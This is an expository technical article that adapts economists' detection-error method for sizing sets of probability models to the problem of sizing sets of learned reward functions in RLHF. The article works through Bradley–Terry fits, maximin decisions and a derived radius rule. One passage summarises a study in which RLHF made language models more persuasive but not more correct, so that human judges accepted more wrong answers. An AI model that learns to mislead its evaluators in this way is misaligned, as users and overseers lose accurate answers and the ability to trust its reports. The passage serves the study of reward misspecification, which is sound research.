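# Whether statistical indistinguishability can size a set of AI objectives

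## What does it mean to size a set of objectives?

In machine learning, an objective, or reward function, is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Developers train a system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well under the rule. It is easy to write a rule for chess, such as one point for a win and none for a loss. Nobody knows how to write one for the quality of an answer to an open question, so developers learn a rule from people's judgments and then train the system to score well under it.

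An objective learned this way can be wrong. One precaution is to ask the system to do acceptably well under every objective close enough to the learned one. Someone then has to decide how close is close enough, which determines the size of the set. Economists face the same decision when they guard a policy against errors in a probability model. They often keep the models that a statistical test on the available data could not easily distinguish from their preferred one. Whether this method also works for objectives depends a good deal on how people learn objectives.

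### From comparisons to a reward

People are bad at putting precise numbers on how much they like something. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives this as one reason rewards are hard to write by hand. Comparing two things is easier, so researchers usually collect data through queries, showing a person two answers and asking which is better.

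In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such comparisons, fit a reward model (a neural network that predicts reward) to them, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls this the dominant way to align language models. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), chat-based RLHF data made up the vast majority of the company's alignment training at the time of Claude 4.

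To get from choices to numbers, a developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the reward of answer y and r(z) that of answer z, then

P(a person prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap in reward. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Under this model, people make mistakes, but they make fewer when the gap is larger, so a developer can infer how much better an answer is from how often people choose it. Fitting the model means searching for the reward function that makes people's observed choices most probable.

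Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to every score changes no difference between scores, and so no prediction. Even a perfect fit therefore fixes the scores only up to a constant, which is harmless. A more serious limit is that their guarantee that the fit recovers people's real preferences covers only the kinds of pairs that appear in the data. If the choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, the procedure still returns the reward function whose predictions come nearest on those pairs.

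### An assistant that is correct, or persuasive, or both

Suppose an assistant's answers vary in two qualities, correctness and persuasiveness, and that the reward people care about is

reward = a × correctness + b × persuasiveness.

The developer can measure both qualities but does not know the weights a and b. This is a small example of the linear reward in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that only the weights need learning.

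Now suppose that in every pair the developer queries, the better answer is one unit higher on both correctness and persuasiveness. The gap in reward is then always a + b. If people pick the better answer 73% of the time, the best fit has a + b = 1.

Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 predicts 73% on every query. With a = 1 and b = 0, only correctness counts; with a = 0 and b = 1, only sounding right counts; and with a = 2 and b = −1, persuasiveness is a fault. The fitting procedure has to return one of these pairs or something in between. Many procedures favour small weights, and the smallest pair that adds up to 1 is a = b = ½. That pair will serve as the baseline, the single best-fitting objective that the set is built around.

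Some real preference data have this shape. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of bias in reward models, a reward model trained on a public preference dataset learns surface cues because they do predict which answer people chose in that dataset. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces the problem to the label, which records a choice but not the quality that drove it. On mathematics tasks, the model can end up rewarding detailed solutions when the developer wanted it to reward correct ones.

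*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when training then pushes on the wrong quality. They trained small language models by RLHF on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then had people judge the outputs, with a limit of three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, but correctness barely changed. In one of the reading set-ups, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. The cause differs somewhat from the one in the example, since these judges were fooled, whereas the people in the example choose sensibly and the developer merely queries unhelpful pairs. But the study shows that training can make outputs more persuasive without making them more correct, and that people may not notice.

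### The candidate set and its radius

The candidate set is a collection of objectives, and the system is asked to do acceptably well under every one of them. Regan and Boutilier use a "feasible reward set" of this kind, which may reflect bounds stated by an expert, answers to queries, or observed behaviour. The radius is the greatest distance allowed between the baseline and any objective in the set.

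Given the set, the system needs a way to choose. The cautious rule is maximin: score each action by the lowest reward it gets from any candidate, and take the action whose lowest score is highest. In symbols, with R for the candidate set,

choose the action x that maximises [ the minimum over r in R of r(x) ].

Zhu and colleagues apply this rule to comparison data. They fit the weights and draw a region around the fit large enough to contain the true weights with high probability. They then choose the policy (a rule for choosing answers) whose worst case across the region is best. The region shrinks as they collect more comparisons.

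The example shows what the radius does. The assistant can give a slick wrong answer, with correctness −1 and persuasiveness 4; give a sound answer, with 1 for both; or decline to answer, with 0 for both. Declining is the safe default because its reward is zero whatever the weights are. For now, we measure distance from the baseline in the most naive way, as the straight-line distance between pairs of weights. The worst-case rewards are as follows.

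| Action | Radius 0 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slick wrong answer | 1.50 | 0.26 | −1.80 |
| Sound answer | 1.00 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At radius zero, the set contains only one objective, and the assistant trusts it fully and chooses the slick answer. From a radius of about 0.18 to about 0.71, it chooses the sound answer. At every radius above about 0.71, it declines.

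Published work has examples of both ends of the table. On the trusting end, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four actions in which following the single best fit loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. The maximin policy's loss in the same problem shrinks towards zero as the data grow. There is also experimental evidence from a controlled study by Gao and colleagues, described in Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As training continued, a language model's score under the learned reward kept rising, while its score under a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for the truth, peaked and then fell.

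Maximin can also fail by being over-cautious. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, consider the case where each answer is either good (1) or bad (0), and keep every reward function that agrees with the data so far. They construct a class of reward functions in which, on a new question with two possible answers, some of the remaining functions rate only the first answer as good and others only the second. Each answer's worst-case reward is therefore zero, so maximin cannot choose between them. The failure is due to the maximin rule, since they also prove that another procedure, which learns to compare answers in pairs and runs a tournament among them, learns to pick good answers in this class.

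Where no refusal with a guaranteed value exists, excessive caution takes a different form. In the model that Wang and colleagues study, a growing radius pushes the policy towards picking responses uniformly at random. They also ran a comparison on a small language model, measuring improvement under a separate reward model that played no part in training. Worst-case training peaked at 0.79. Standard training that trusted the learned reward outright reached 1.20. That is one benchmark with one way of setting the radius, but it is enough to rule out the comfortable idea that a larger set is always the safer choice. (Their own method, which reached 1.43, judges a policy by its regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy under the same candidate. Regan and Boutilier likewise prefer regret, on the ground that maximin makes for conservative policies.)

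### Two reasons for doubt

Straight-line distance was a poor choice because it takes no account of the evidence. At a radius of 0.8, the set includes a = b = −0.05. Under those weights, a correct and convincing answer is worse than no answer, and people would be expected to pick the better answer less than half the time. A few hundred queries in which people picked the better answer 73% of the time would make those weights extremely implausible. The set also leaves out a = 2 and b = −1, which is more than 2 units from the baseline but fits every query exactly as well.

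The basic tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one candidate divided by their probability under another. If people picked the better answer in k queries out of n, and a candidate gives that choice a probability of p each time, the probability of the whole record under that candidate is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). A ratio near 1 means the data hardly favour either candidate.

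The baseline predicts that people will pick the better answer in 73% of queries, while a candidate whose weights add up to ½ predicts 62%. If people pick it in 7 queries out of 10, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 in the baseline's favour, which is almost no evidence. If they pick it in 73 out of 100, the ratio is about 13. The uncertainty after 10 queries came from having too little data, so asking more queries of the same kind reduces it.

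The baseline and the candidate with a = 2 and b = −1 both give the better answer a probability of 73%, so the ratio is exactly 1 after any number of queries. The two candidates are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same probability to every possible data set, so this kind of data cannot distinguish them.

This difficulty is familiar in reward learning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out, for several sources of data, which reward functions would remain possible even with unlimited data. It adds that the remaining ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidates lead to the same decision. In the example, they lead to different decisions, because the sound answer is worth 1 under every pair of weights that adds up to 1, while the slick answer is worth 4 if only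 persuasiveness counts and −1 if only correctness does.

Comparisons don't always have this flaw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a favourable case in which people see everything relevant, choose according to the logistic formula, and compare every possible course of action. Unlimited data would then determine the best policy. In the example, the developer could avoid the problem by asking about a pair that differs only in correctness. Knowing which pair to add is harder when nobody has listed the qualities that matter.

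Sometimes the obstacle is how much attention people pay to the answers they compare. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when one answer is fluent but subtly misleading. Both can produce choices near 50–50, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives both a small gap in reward. Xing proves that, in general, no method of analysis can separate the size of the gap from the attention people paid to it using comparison records alone.

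The economists' rule uses the likelihood ratio to set a radius. It admits candidates whose detection-error probability is high enough. This probability is roughly how often a test based on that ratio would pick the wrong one of two candidates. For a candidate that differs from the baseline in a + b, it depends on the number of queries. For a = 2 and b = −1, the test does no better than a coin toss, however many queries there are. Can a rule based on how hard candidates are to tell apart still choose a sensible size for the set when some of the candidates that matter most can't be told apart at all?

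## How do economists size a set of models with detection errors?

The rule comes from economists who wanted to describe people who use a probability model without fully believing it. In most macroeconomic models, households and firms know exactly how the economy works, an assumption called rational expectations. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection*, point out that this is odd, because the economists who build and test such models have too little data to choose between rival models and stay in doubt. The usual defence of the assumption, that people would eventually notice any gap between their beliefs and the facts, gives them an infinite history of observations. Anderson and colleagues instead give the people in their model a limited data set and doubts about as large as an econometrician's.

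Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, with several co-authors, developed a procedure for deciding how large those doubts should be:

1. Fix a baseline model.
2. Let an imaginary adversary distort the baseline to make the decision-maker worse off, at a cost that rises with the size of the distortion.
3. Solve for the best decision and the most damaging distortion together. The distorted model is the worst-case model.
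4. Compute how often a likelihood-ratio test on T observations would confuse the worst-case model with the baseline.
5. If the test would almost never confuse them, the fear is far-fetched, so raise the cost of distortion. If the test is close to a coin toss, lower the cost. Repeat until the error reaches a chosen level, such as 10%.

### The cost of a distortion

The standard measure of the size of a distortion is relative entropy. If p is the baseline and q the alternative, the relative entropy of q is

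the average of log( q(x) / p(x) ), with x drawn from q.

Relative entropy is the average log likelihood ratio when the alternative is true, or roughly how much evidence against the baseline one observation provides. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Suppose x is normal with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 under the baseline and mean w under the alternative. The log ratio is then wx − w²/2. Since x averages w under the alternative, the relative entropy is w² − w²/2 = w²/2.

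Economists use this measure in two ways. In the constraint form, the adversary has a budget η and

minimises the average value under q, over all q with relative entropy at most η.

In the penalty form, the adversary may choose any model but pays a price θ for each unit of relative entropy, and so

minimises [ the average value under q + θ × the relative entropy of q ].

The budget η is a radius in the sense of the previous section. Under fairly general conditions, each budget has a matching penalty on distortion, θ, that produces the same worst case. Applied work mostly uses the penalty because the problem is then easier to solve. A high θ penalizes distortion heavily and means the decision-maker has few doubts about the baseline. If θ is infinite, the decision-maker trusts the baseline completely.

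In the penalty form, the worst-case model multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome by exp(−value/θ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The same method also applies to reward models. For a fair coin that pays 1 or 0, the adversary lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 45% when θ = 5, and to 27% when θ = 1. If the baseline is a normal distribution and value rises by λ for each unit of the shock, multiplying by exp(−λx/θ) moves the mean by −λ/θ and leaves the spread unchanged, so the mean shift w describes the whole distortion.

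Cateau (2006), in *Guarding Against Large Policy Errors under Model Uncertainty*, works through an example from monetary policy that fits on one page. A central bank chooses the inflation rate π. The public expects inflation of 2%, and unemployment is

U = 4 − (π − 2) + a random shock with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Surprise inflation therefore lowers unemployment, which averages 4% when there is no surprise. The bank wants to keep U² + π² small. If it trusts the model, it sets inflation at 3%. Unemployment then averages 3%, and the loss is 9 + 9 = 18, leaving out a constant that the shock adds under any policy.

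Now an adversary can add w to unemployment, with a penalty of θw². With θ = 2, Cateau's formulas give a worst case of w = 2 and a robust inflation rate of 4%. The losses are as follows.

| Policy | Baseline true (w = 0) | Worst case true (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting, 3% inflation | 18 | 34 |
| Robust, 4% inflation | 20 | 32 |

The robust policy does worse by 2 if the baseline is right and better by 2 if the worst case is right. Whether to make that trade depends on whether it is reasonable to worry about a shift of 2 points, which the bank can't judge from θ alone. Even the meaning of θ = 2 is hard to explain. At θ = 1 or below, the penalty is too weak to restrain the adversary, and the worst case grows without limit. Cateau calls the adversary a metaphor for caution, and the bank needs some way to tell how much caution is reasonable.

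### How often the test would be wrong

The bank can work out each year's shock from its records of past inflation and unemployment. These shocks average 0 under the baseline and 2 under the worst case. In this example, an adversary can harm the bank only by changing how unemployment behaves. The bank's statisticians observe unemployment, so a harmful distortion affects the data they see.

Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, define the detection-error probability as the average of two probabilities: that the worst-case model has the higher likelihood when the baseline generated the data, and that the baseline has the higher likelihood when the worst-case model generated the data. This average depends on θ, because θ determines the worst-case model. Hansen and colleagues propose to set the average to "a reasonable number" and work back to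 θ.

For a constant mean shift, the calculation takes a few lines. Write L for the log likelihood ratio of the worst case to the baseline after T independent observations. Each observation contributes wx − w²/2, so

L = w × (the sum of the T shocks) − Tw²/2.

If the baseline is true, L has a normal distribution with mean −Tw²/2 and standard deviation |w|√T. The test goes wrong when L comes out above zero, which is |w|√T/2 standard deviations above its mean. If the worst case is true, the mean is +Tw²/2 and the standard deviation is the same, so the test goes wrong when L falls below zero, exactly as far away on the other side. The two mistakes are equally likely, and

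detection error = Φ(−|w|√T / 2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The shift and the sample size enter only through |w|√T, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as much data. An error of 10% corresponds to |w|√T = 2.56.

Suppose Cateau's central bank has 25 years of annual data. With w = 2, the detection error is Φ(−5), or about three in ten million, so a bank that planned for this worst case would be guarding against something its own data had almost ruled out. An error of 10% needs w = 0.51, which corresponds to θ of about 6.4 and an inflation rate of 3.26%. The bank ends up a little more cautious than if it had trusted the model, and it can justify that level of caution by pointing to the 10% detection error.

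Most economic models are too complicated for this formula, so economists estimate the error by simulation, generating many artificial histories from each model and counting the mistakes. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* gives an exact method for a common class of models with independent normal shocks.

Anderson and colleagues derive a bound for cases in which the distortion changes with the state of the economy. They work in continuous time, with an unbroken record of length N and a distortion g that shifts the average direction in which the economy moves. Write R for the likelihood ratio of the worst case to the baseline. When the baseline is true, the test errs if R is above 1. When the worst case is true, it errs if R is below 1, and the probability of this equals the baseline average of R over those cases. Putting the two together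 gives

average error = ½ × the baseline average of min(R, 1).

For any α between 0 and 1, min(R, 1) is never larger than R raised to the power α, whose average is easy to compute. If g is constant, that average is exp(−α(1−α)g²N/2), which is smallest at α = ½, so

average error ≤ ½ exp(−g²N / 8).

If g varies, α(1−α)g²/2 accumulates along the economy's path, and the bound is an average over paths generated by a model with a fraction α of the distortion. The bound is fairly loose. In the consumption example that follows, it is 22%, while the exact figure is 10%.

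### Sixty years of American consumption

The best-known application concerns the stock market. Stocks have paid much more than safe bonds, and ordinary dislike of risk doesn't come close to explaining the gap. Economists measure this dislike with a coefficient of risk aversion. Someone with a coefficient of 2 would give up about 1% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%, and someone with a coefficient of 34 would give up about 8%. In 2000, Thomas Tallarini matched asset prices with a coefficient of around 50, according to QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture that reproduces the main calculations in this literature. Robert Lucas replied that no one had found coefficients of 50 or 100 in people's portfolios, their insurance deductibles or the wages of risky occupations.

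Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, reinterpret the coefficient as a measure of doubt. An investor with a coefficient of 1 who fears that the model is wrong, and who penalises distortions at a price θ, ranks consumption plans exactly as Tallarini's very risk-averse investor does. The conversion is

coefficient = 1 + 1 / ((1 − β)θ),

where β is the weight on the next quarter relative to this one, here 0.995. Asset prices alone can't show which kind of investor is in the market. But detection errors give a way to judge whether the doubts are reasonable, which Lucas's evidence about insurance and wages does not.

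The sample is 235 quarters of US consumption after the Second World War. In the baseline, consumption growth averages 0.495% a quarter with a standard deviation of 0.5%. For an error of 10%, |w| = 2.56/√235, or about 0.167. The worst-case model therefore lowers average growth by 0.167 standard deviations, from 0.495% to 0.411% a quarter. Few people would notice the difference within a few years, but after sixty years consumption would be about 18% below the baseline.

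The risk-aversion coefficient needed for a given worst-case shift depends on how long the effects of a shock last. In the random-walk model, a bad quarter lowers consumption permanently. The worst-case shift is 0.005 × (coefficient − 1), so a shift of 0.167 needs a coefficient of about 34. In the trend-stationary model, consumption drifts back towards a fixed trend, closing about 2% of the remaining gap each quarter. A shock therefore does less lifetime damage, and under the same penalty the adversary chooses a shift only about a fifth as large. Reaching 0.167 requires a penalty about five times lower, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 168.

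The table gives QuantEcon's coefficients for several error levels, together with the shift and the worst-case annual growth rate that its formulas imply.

| Detection error | Shift (w, absolute value) | Worst-case growth per year, random walk | Risk aversion, random walk | Risk aversion, trend-stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.033 | 1.91% | 8 | 34 |
| 20% | 0.110 | 1.76% | 23 | 110 |
| 10% | 0.167 | 1.65% | 34 | 168 |
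| 5% | 0.215 | 1.55% | 44 | 215 |
| 1% | 0.303 | 1.37% | 62 | 303 |

A coefficient of 34 represents more doubt in the random-walk model than in the trend-stationary model. A statistical test between the investor's worst case and the baseline errs 10% of the time in the first model and 40% of the time in the second. Economists who carried the coefficient from one model to the other would therefore change the amount of doubt without noticing. Using the same error level in both models keeps the doubt fixed, and Barillas and colleagues find that the two models then give virtually identical asset prices and costs of model uncertainty.

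The reward that investors demand for bearing uncertainty is close to |w|, and Anderson and colleagues use this to connect market prices to detection errors. At a detection error of 10%, the random-walk model produces a reward per unit of risk of about 0.17, roughly two-thirds of the 0.25 in the data. Matching the data in full requires an error of about 3% in both models, with coefficients of about 50 and 245. (The lecture's text gives 75 instead of 245, but this doesn't match its formulas.) Moderate doubts can therefore explain much of what previously required extreme risk aversion, but a 10% error leaves about a third of the reward unexplained.

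On this reading, QuantEcon calculates that removing doubt about the random-walk model, at a detection error probability of 10%, would be worth 8.7% of consumption to the investor, compared with 0.25% for removing the ordinary ups and downs in consumption.

### Doubts with a half-life

In the consumption example, the adversary lowers growth by the same amount every quarter. Hansen and Sargent (2016), in *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty*, want a set that also includes models whose parameters differ from the baseline's or vary over time. They size it by how quickly a statistician's detection errors would become rare as data accumulate.

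Their measure is Chernoff entropy, which builds on the same inequality as the continuous-time bound. It raises the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, finds how fast the average shrinks as the sample grows, and picks the power that gives the fastest rate. If mistakes shrank at exactly that rate, which we can call χ, their probability after T periods would be ½exp(−χT), and it would halve every

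(log 2) / χ

periods. Hansen and Sargent choose a half-life and adjust the size of the set until the worst-case model has it.

They try half-lives of 60, 80 and 120 quarters. For a constant shift, χ is w²/8, so the 10% example above has a half-life of 198 quarters, or about fifty years. Their three half-lives are shorter and therefore more permissive. With a constant shift and 235 quarters of data, they would correspond to detection errors of about 1%, 2% and 5%.

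In the first example, growth has a slow-moving component, which the worst-case model makes lower on average and more persistent. Long-run consumption growth falls from 0.50% a quarter in the baseline to 0.22% with a half-life of 120 quarters, and to 0.07%, close to permanent stagnation, with a half-life of 60.

Hansen and Sargent warn against taking the half-life too literally, because the true rate at which mistakes shrink isn't constant. They also consider a radius of zero, which would leave only models that no amount of data could separate from the baseline. In the assistant example, the weights a = 2 and b = −1 would be in that set, and so in every larger one. *Sets of Models* deliberately also admits models that data could separate from the baseline, but only slowly. A later paper, *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020), distinguishes a decision-maker's specific alternatives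 from vaguer ones that are statistically close to them.

### Fixing the set before the decision

In the Hansen–Sargent procedure, an economist picks the penalty θ, solves a particular decision problem, computes the error for that problem's worst case, and changes θ if the error is unreasonable. So two decisions based on the same baseline and data can end up with different penalties. Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object to this order of steps. They also point out that the theory starts from a bounded set of models, while in practice economists replace the bound with a fixed penalty.

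They fix the set first, using the power of a test, which is the probability that it rejects the baseline when the alternative is true. An alternative belongs to the set if the most powerful test with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the baseline has less than 80% power against it. For a constant shift, the power is Φ(−1.64 + |w|√T). It reaches 80% when −1.64 + |w|√T = 0.84, so the radius is

k = 2.48 / √T.

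The 10% rule gives a size of 2.56/√T, almost the same as the other convention, although the two have different starting points. An ordinary one-sided confidence bound at the 5% level gives a smaller size, 1.64/√T, which Balter and Pelsser interpret as accepting 50% power.

The main theorem extends the result to shifts that vary. The shift can depend on the whole history in any way, and as long as it never exceeds k in either direction, the test's power still can't exceed 80%. The proof shows that power is greatest when the shift is always at its limit. One alternative of this kind takes a process that starts at zero and pushes it further from zero on whichever side it is on, which changes the shape of its distribution and increases its variance but leaves its average at zero. The radius, measured as relative entropy over the whole horizon, is ½ × 2.48², or about 3.08.

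Balter and Pelsser use T for the number of future years over which the decision-maker expects the basic structure of the economy to hold, rather than for the length of the historical record, as in the consumption example. The test is one that someone might run at the end of those years. Their reason is that the past data have already been used to fit the baseline and may not show how the future will differ. The published version, *Quantifying ambiguity bounds via time-consistent sets of indistinguishable models* (Balter and Pelsser, 2021), keeps this forward-looking test.

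### Why 10%?

The 10% error is a convention, much like the 5% significance level in applied statistics, and doesn't follow from any theorem. Setting the error at 50% would admit only models that no test on the sample could distinguish from the baseline, while setting it near zero would admit almost any model. QuantEcon calls 10% conservative, but the half-lives in *Sets of Models* imply lower errors and so larger sets. Lowering the error from 20% to 5% nearly doubles the shift.

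If trained econometricians with the same data would often pick the wrong model, it is hard to call an investor unreasonable for worrying about making the same mistake. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, therefore offer detection errors as a way to keep the amount of caution empirically plausible. This argument supports a range of detection error probabilities better than it supports any one value.

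The method also has a weakness because it uses the same data twice. The baseline in the consumption example takes its average growth rate from the same 235 quarters used to calculate the detection errors. QuantEcon describes the worst-case growth rates at error levels of 5–20% as inside or very near a band of two standard errors around this estimate. That description is fair at 20%, where the worst case is 1.7 standard errors away, but the distance grows to 2.6 standard errors at 10% and 3.3 at 5%. For a record that averages exactly the baseline rate, the likelihood ratio is about 27 to 1 against the 10% worst case. A Bayesian who started with even odds would then give that worst case a probability of about 4%.

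The 10% figure is an average over all the samples that either model might have produced, including unlucky ones in which growth falls between the two. It doesn't account for the actual record, which sits right at the baseline, so a 10% detection error shouldn't be read as a 10% chance that the worst case is true. The forward-looking test avoids this problem because it involves no claim about what past data have shown.

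Hansen and colleagues raise a further doubt about their own measure. They compare an economy in which people observe the sources of their income with one in which people see only the total and have to estimate the parts. They expected the harder task to raise the price of uncertainty, but with the detection error held constant, it made little difference. They suspect that the detection error doesn't properly penalise the second model's extra complexity, and they are not ready to give up their hunch.

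Defenders can answer Balter and Pelsser's objection more directly. *Sets of Models* opens with a 1952 remark by the statistician I. J. Good that a minimax solution is reasonable only if the person using it considers the least favourable distribution reasonable. On that view, an economist should examine the worst case for each decision, because a worst case that nobody believes is a reason to shrink the set. The drawback is that the set then depends on the particular decision as well as the evidence, so someone who wants one candidate set for many decisions has more reason to follow Balter and Pelsser.

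Anderson and colleagues judge detection errors mainly against what economists did before. Economists who used maximin over several models had no workable way to say which models belonged in the set. With a detection error, readers at least have a number they can dispute, and they can recompute the results at 20% or 5% if they prefer.

### What the method takes for granted

The calculation needs a sample of known size. With 235 quarters of data, a given error level determines the radius, and four times as many quarters would halve it. Someone has to decide which observations count, and Balter and Pelsser's version replaces this decision with a guess about how long the structure of the economy will last.

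The method also needs a credible baseline at the centre of the set. Decision-makers in this literature distrust their model but still treat it as a good approximation. Anderson and colleagues note that in applications, economists usually go further and assume that the baseline generated the data, so the decision-maker's fear of misspecification is "just in his head". This assumption is convenient because it lets the economist and the people in the model share one baseline. But the method measures every distance from that baseline. If the truth is far from the baseline, a model gains no credibility from being hard to distinguish from the baseline.

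The test compares only two models, both fully specified. In practice, statisticians face many possible alternatives and don't know in advance which one to look for. Hansen and Sargent acknowledge that a test of one pair oversimplifies the problem. Knowing a shift's exact size and direction makes it easier to detect, so the detection error tends to understate how long a real decision-maker would stay in doubt.

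Finally, the decision-maker in the basic method doesn't try to learn which model is right. Anderson and colleagues justify this by discounting. Lowering the error from 10% to 1% in the consumption example would take about 540 more quarters of data, or 135 years. At that example's discount factor, a benefit that far off counts for about 7% as much as the same benefit today, so it makes sense to treat the doubt as permanent and plan around it. The argument depends on data arriving slowly and nobody being able to speed them up. Even in economics, the assumption that the decision-maker doesn't learn can be relaxed. Hansen and Sargent (2010) study a consumer who does try to work out which model is right, and whose fear of misspecification still makes that consumer pessimistic.

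## What does the same calculation give for pairwise preferences?

The economists' calculation needs a sample, two fully specified probability models and a likelihood ratio, and preference data can supply all of them. The sample is a list of answers to queries. The Bradley–Terry formula turns an objective into a probability model by converting differences in reward into choice probabilities.

This translation appears to be unpublished. The ingredients (the Bradley–Terry likelihood, the Chernoff bound and the Fisher information) are standard, but the steps below that turn them into a radius are new, as are the numbers for the assistant. The closest published result is Xing's on how many comparisons it takes to learn which of two answers is better, which serves as a check later.

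### The likelihood ratio for two objectives

Take a fixed list of n queries with independent answers. For query i, let gᵢ be the gap in reward between the two answers under the baseline, and gᵢ + dᵢ the gap under the candidate, so that dᵢ measures how far the two objectives disagree about that query. The Bradley–Terry formula turns gᵢ into pᵢ, the baseline's probability that the person picks the first answer, and gᵢ + dᵢ into qᵢ, the candidate's. Let cᵢ be 1 if the person picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. The log likelihood ratio of the candidate to the baseline is

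L = the sum over queries of [ cᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − cᵢ) log((1 − qᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ)) ].

Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds of a choice are simply the gap in reward, so this reduces to

L = the sum over queries of [ cᵢdᵢ − A(gᵢ + dᵢ) + A(gᵢ) ], where A(g) = log(1 + exp(g)).

As before, the test picks the candidate if L is above zero and the baseline if it is below. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) reviews why no other rule has a lower average error when both hypotheses are fully specified.

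In the assistant example, every query has a gap of 1 under the baseline, so L depends only on how often people pick the better answer. If a candidate's weights add up to ½, the test selects it over the baseline when people pick the better answer in fewer than 67.8% of queries. The exact error, calculated from the binomial distribution, is about 35% after 10 queries and 12% after 100.

When the queries differ from one another, this shortcut fails, but the Chernoff bound still works. For any α between 0 and 1,

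average error ≤ ½ × the product over queries of [ pᵢ^(1−α) × qᵢ^α + (1 − pᵢ)^(1−α) × (1 − qᵢ)^α ].

A query's factor equals 1 if the two objectives predict the same choice probability and is smaller otherwise. A developer can therefore check how much each query on a planned list would contribute, without assuming that n is large or the objectives are close. The calculation has to use the same α for every query. With α = ½, the bound for the 100 queries above is 25%, about twice the true error.

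### The 5.8/√n rule

A simpler formula is available when the two objectives disagree only a little about each query. The slope of A is the choice probability p, and the slope of p is

I = p(1 − p).

So A(g + d) is approximately A(g) + pd + Id²/2, and

L ≈ the sum over queries of [ (cᵢ − pᵢ)dᵢ − Iᵢdᵢ²/2 ].

Write D² for the sum of Iᵢdᵢ² over all queries. If the baseline is true, cᵢ averages pᵢ and has variance Iᵢ, so L has mean −D²/2 and variance D². If the candidate is true, the mean is about +D²/2 and the variance is nearly the same. With many queries L is close to normal, which is the situation in QuantEcon's consumption example, with D in place of |w|√T. Hence

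detection error ≈ Φ(−D/2),

and if every query has the same d and the same I,

detection error ≈ Φ(−d√(nI) / 2).

An error of 10% again corresponds to D = 2.56. In the assistant example, p is 0.731 and I is 0.197, so

d = 2.56 / √(0.197n) ≈ 5.8 / √n.

With 235 queries, as many as there are quarters of consumption data, d is 0.38. The candidate set then contains objectives whose weights add up to between 0.62 and 1.38, which means people would pick the better answer between 65% and 80% of the time. In an exact binomial calculation, the error is about 9% at the lower end and 11% at the upper end, so the approximation is good enough for choosing a radius. The lower end is slightly easier to detect because choices closer to 50–50 carry more information about the gap.

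In the consumption example, each quarter was equally informative whatever the baseline growth rate. Here the information I depends on the gap between the two answers. It is highest, at ¼, when they are equally good, and falls to 0.045 at a gap of 3, where people pick the better answer 95% of the time. The 10% radius is 5.1/√n in the first case and about 12/√n in the second. A developer who queries only easy pairs therefore learns which answers are better but little about how much better.

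In Xing's result, a person's limited attention multiplies the gap in reward by a factor β, so telling a gap of δ from a gap of −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) comparisons. The detection-error formula gives the same dependence on β and δ, along with the constant. The scaled gaps differ by 2βδ and I is close to ¼, so an error of 10% requires n = 6.6/(β²δ²). For a gap of 0.2, that is about 160 comparisons at full attention and about 660 at half attention.

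Careless answers have a similar effect. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) studied rankings of student work and simulated judgments made partly by coin toss. At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices did little damage to the rankings. The radius is more sensitive because it depends on the size of the gaps between items, while a ranking needs only their order. In the assistant example, if 30% of answers are coin tosses and the developer knows it, each query carries only 43% as much information, so the same radius takes 2.3 times as many queries.

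The approximation fails when two objectives match on nearly every pair but differ extremely on one. Suppose the candidate predicts that people will never pick the better answer in one pair, and matches the baseline on the other 234. If the baseline is true, people still pick the worse answer in that pair 27% of the time, and when they do, the test wrongly selects the candidate. If the candidate is true, the test is always right. The average error is 13%, so this candidate belongs to the 10% set even though its difference from the baseline on that pair is unlimited. A second such pair would reduce the error to under 4%.

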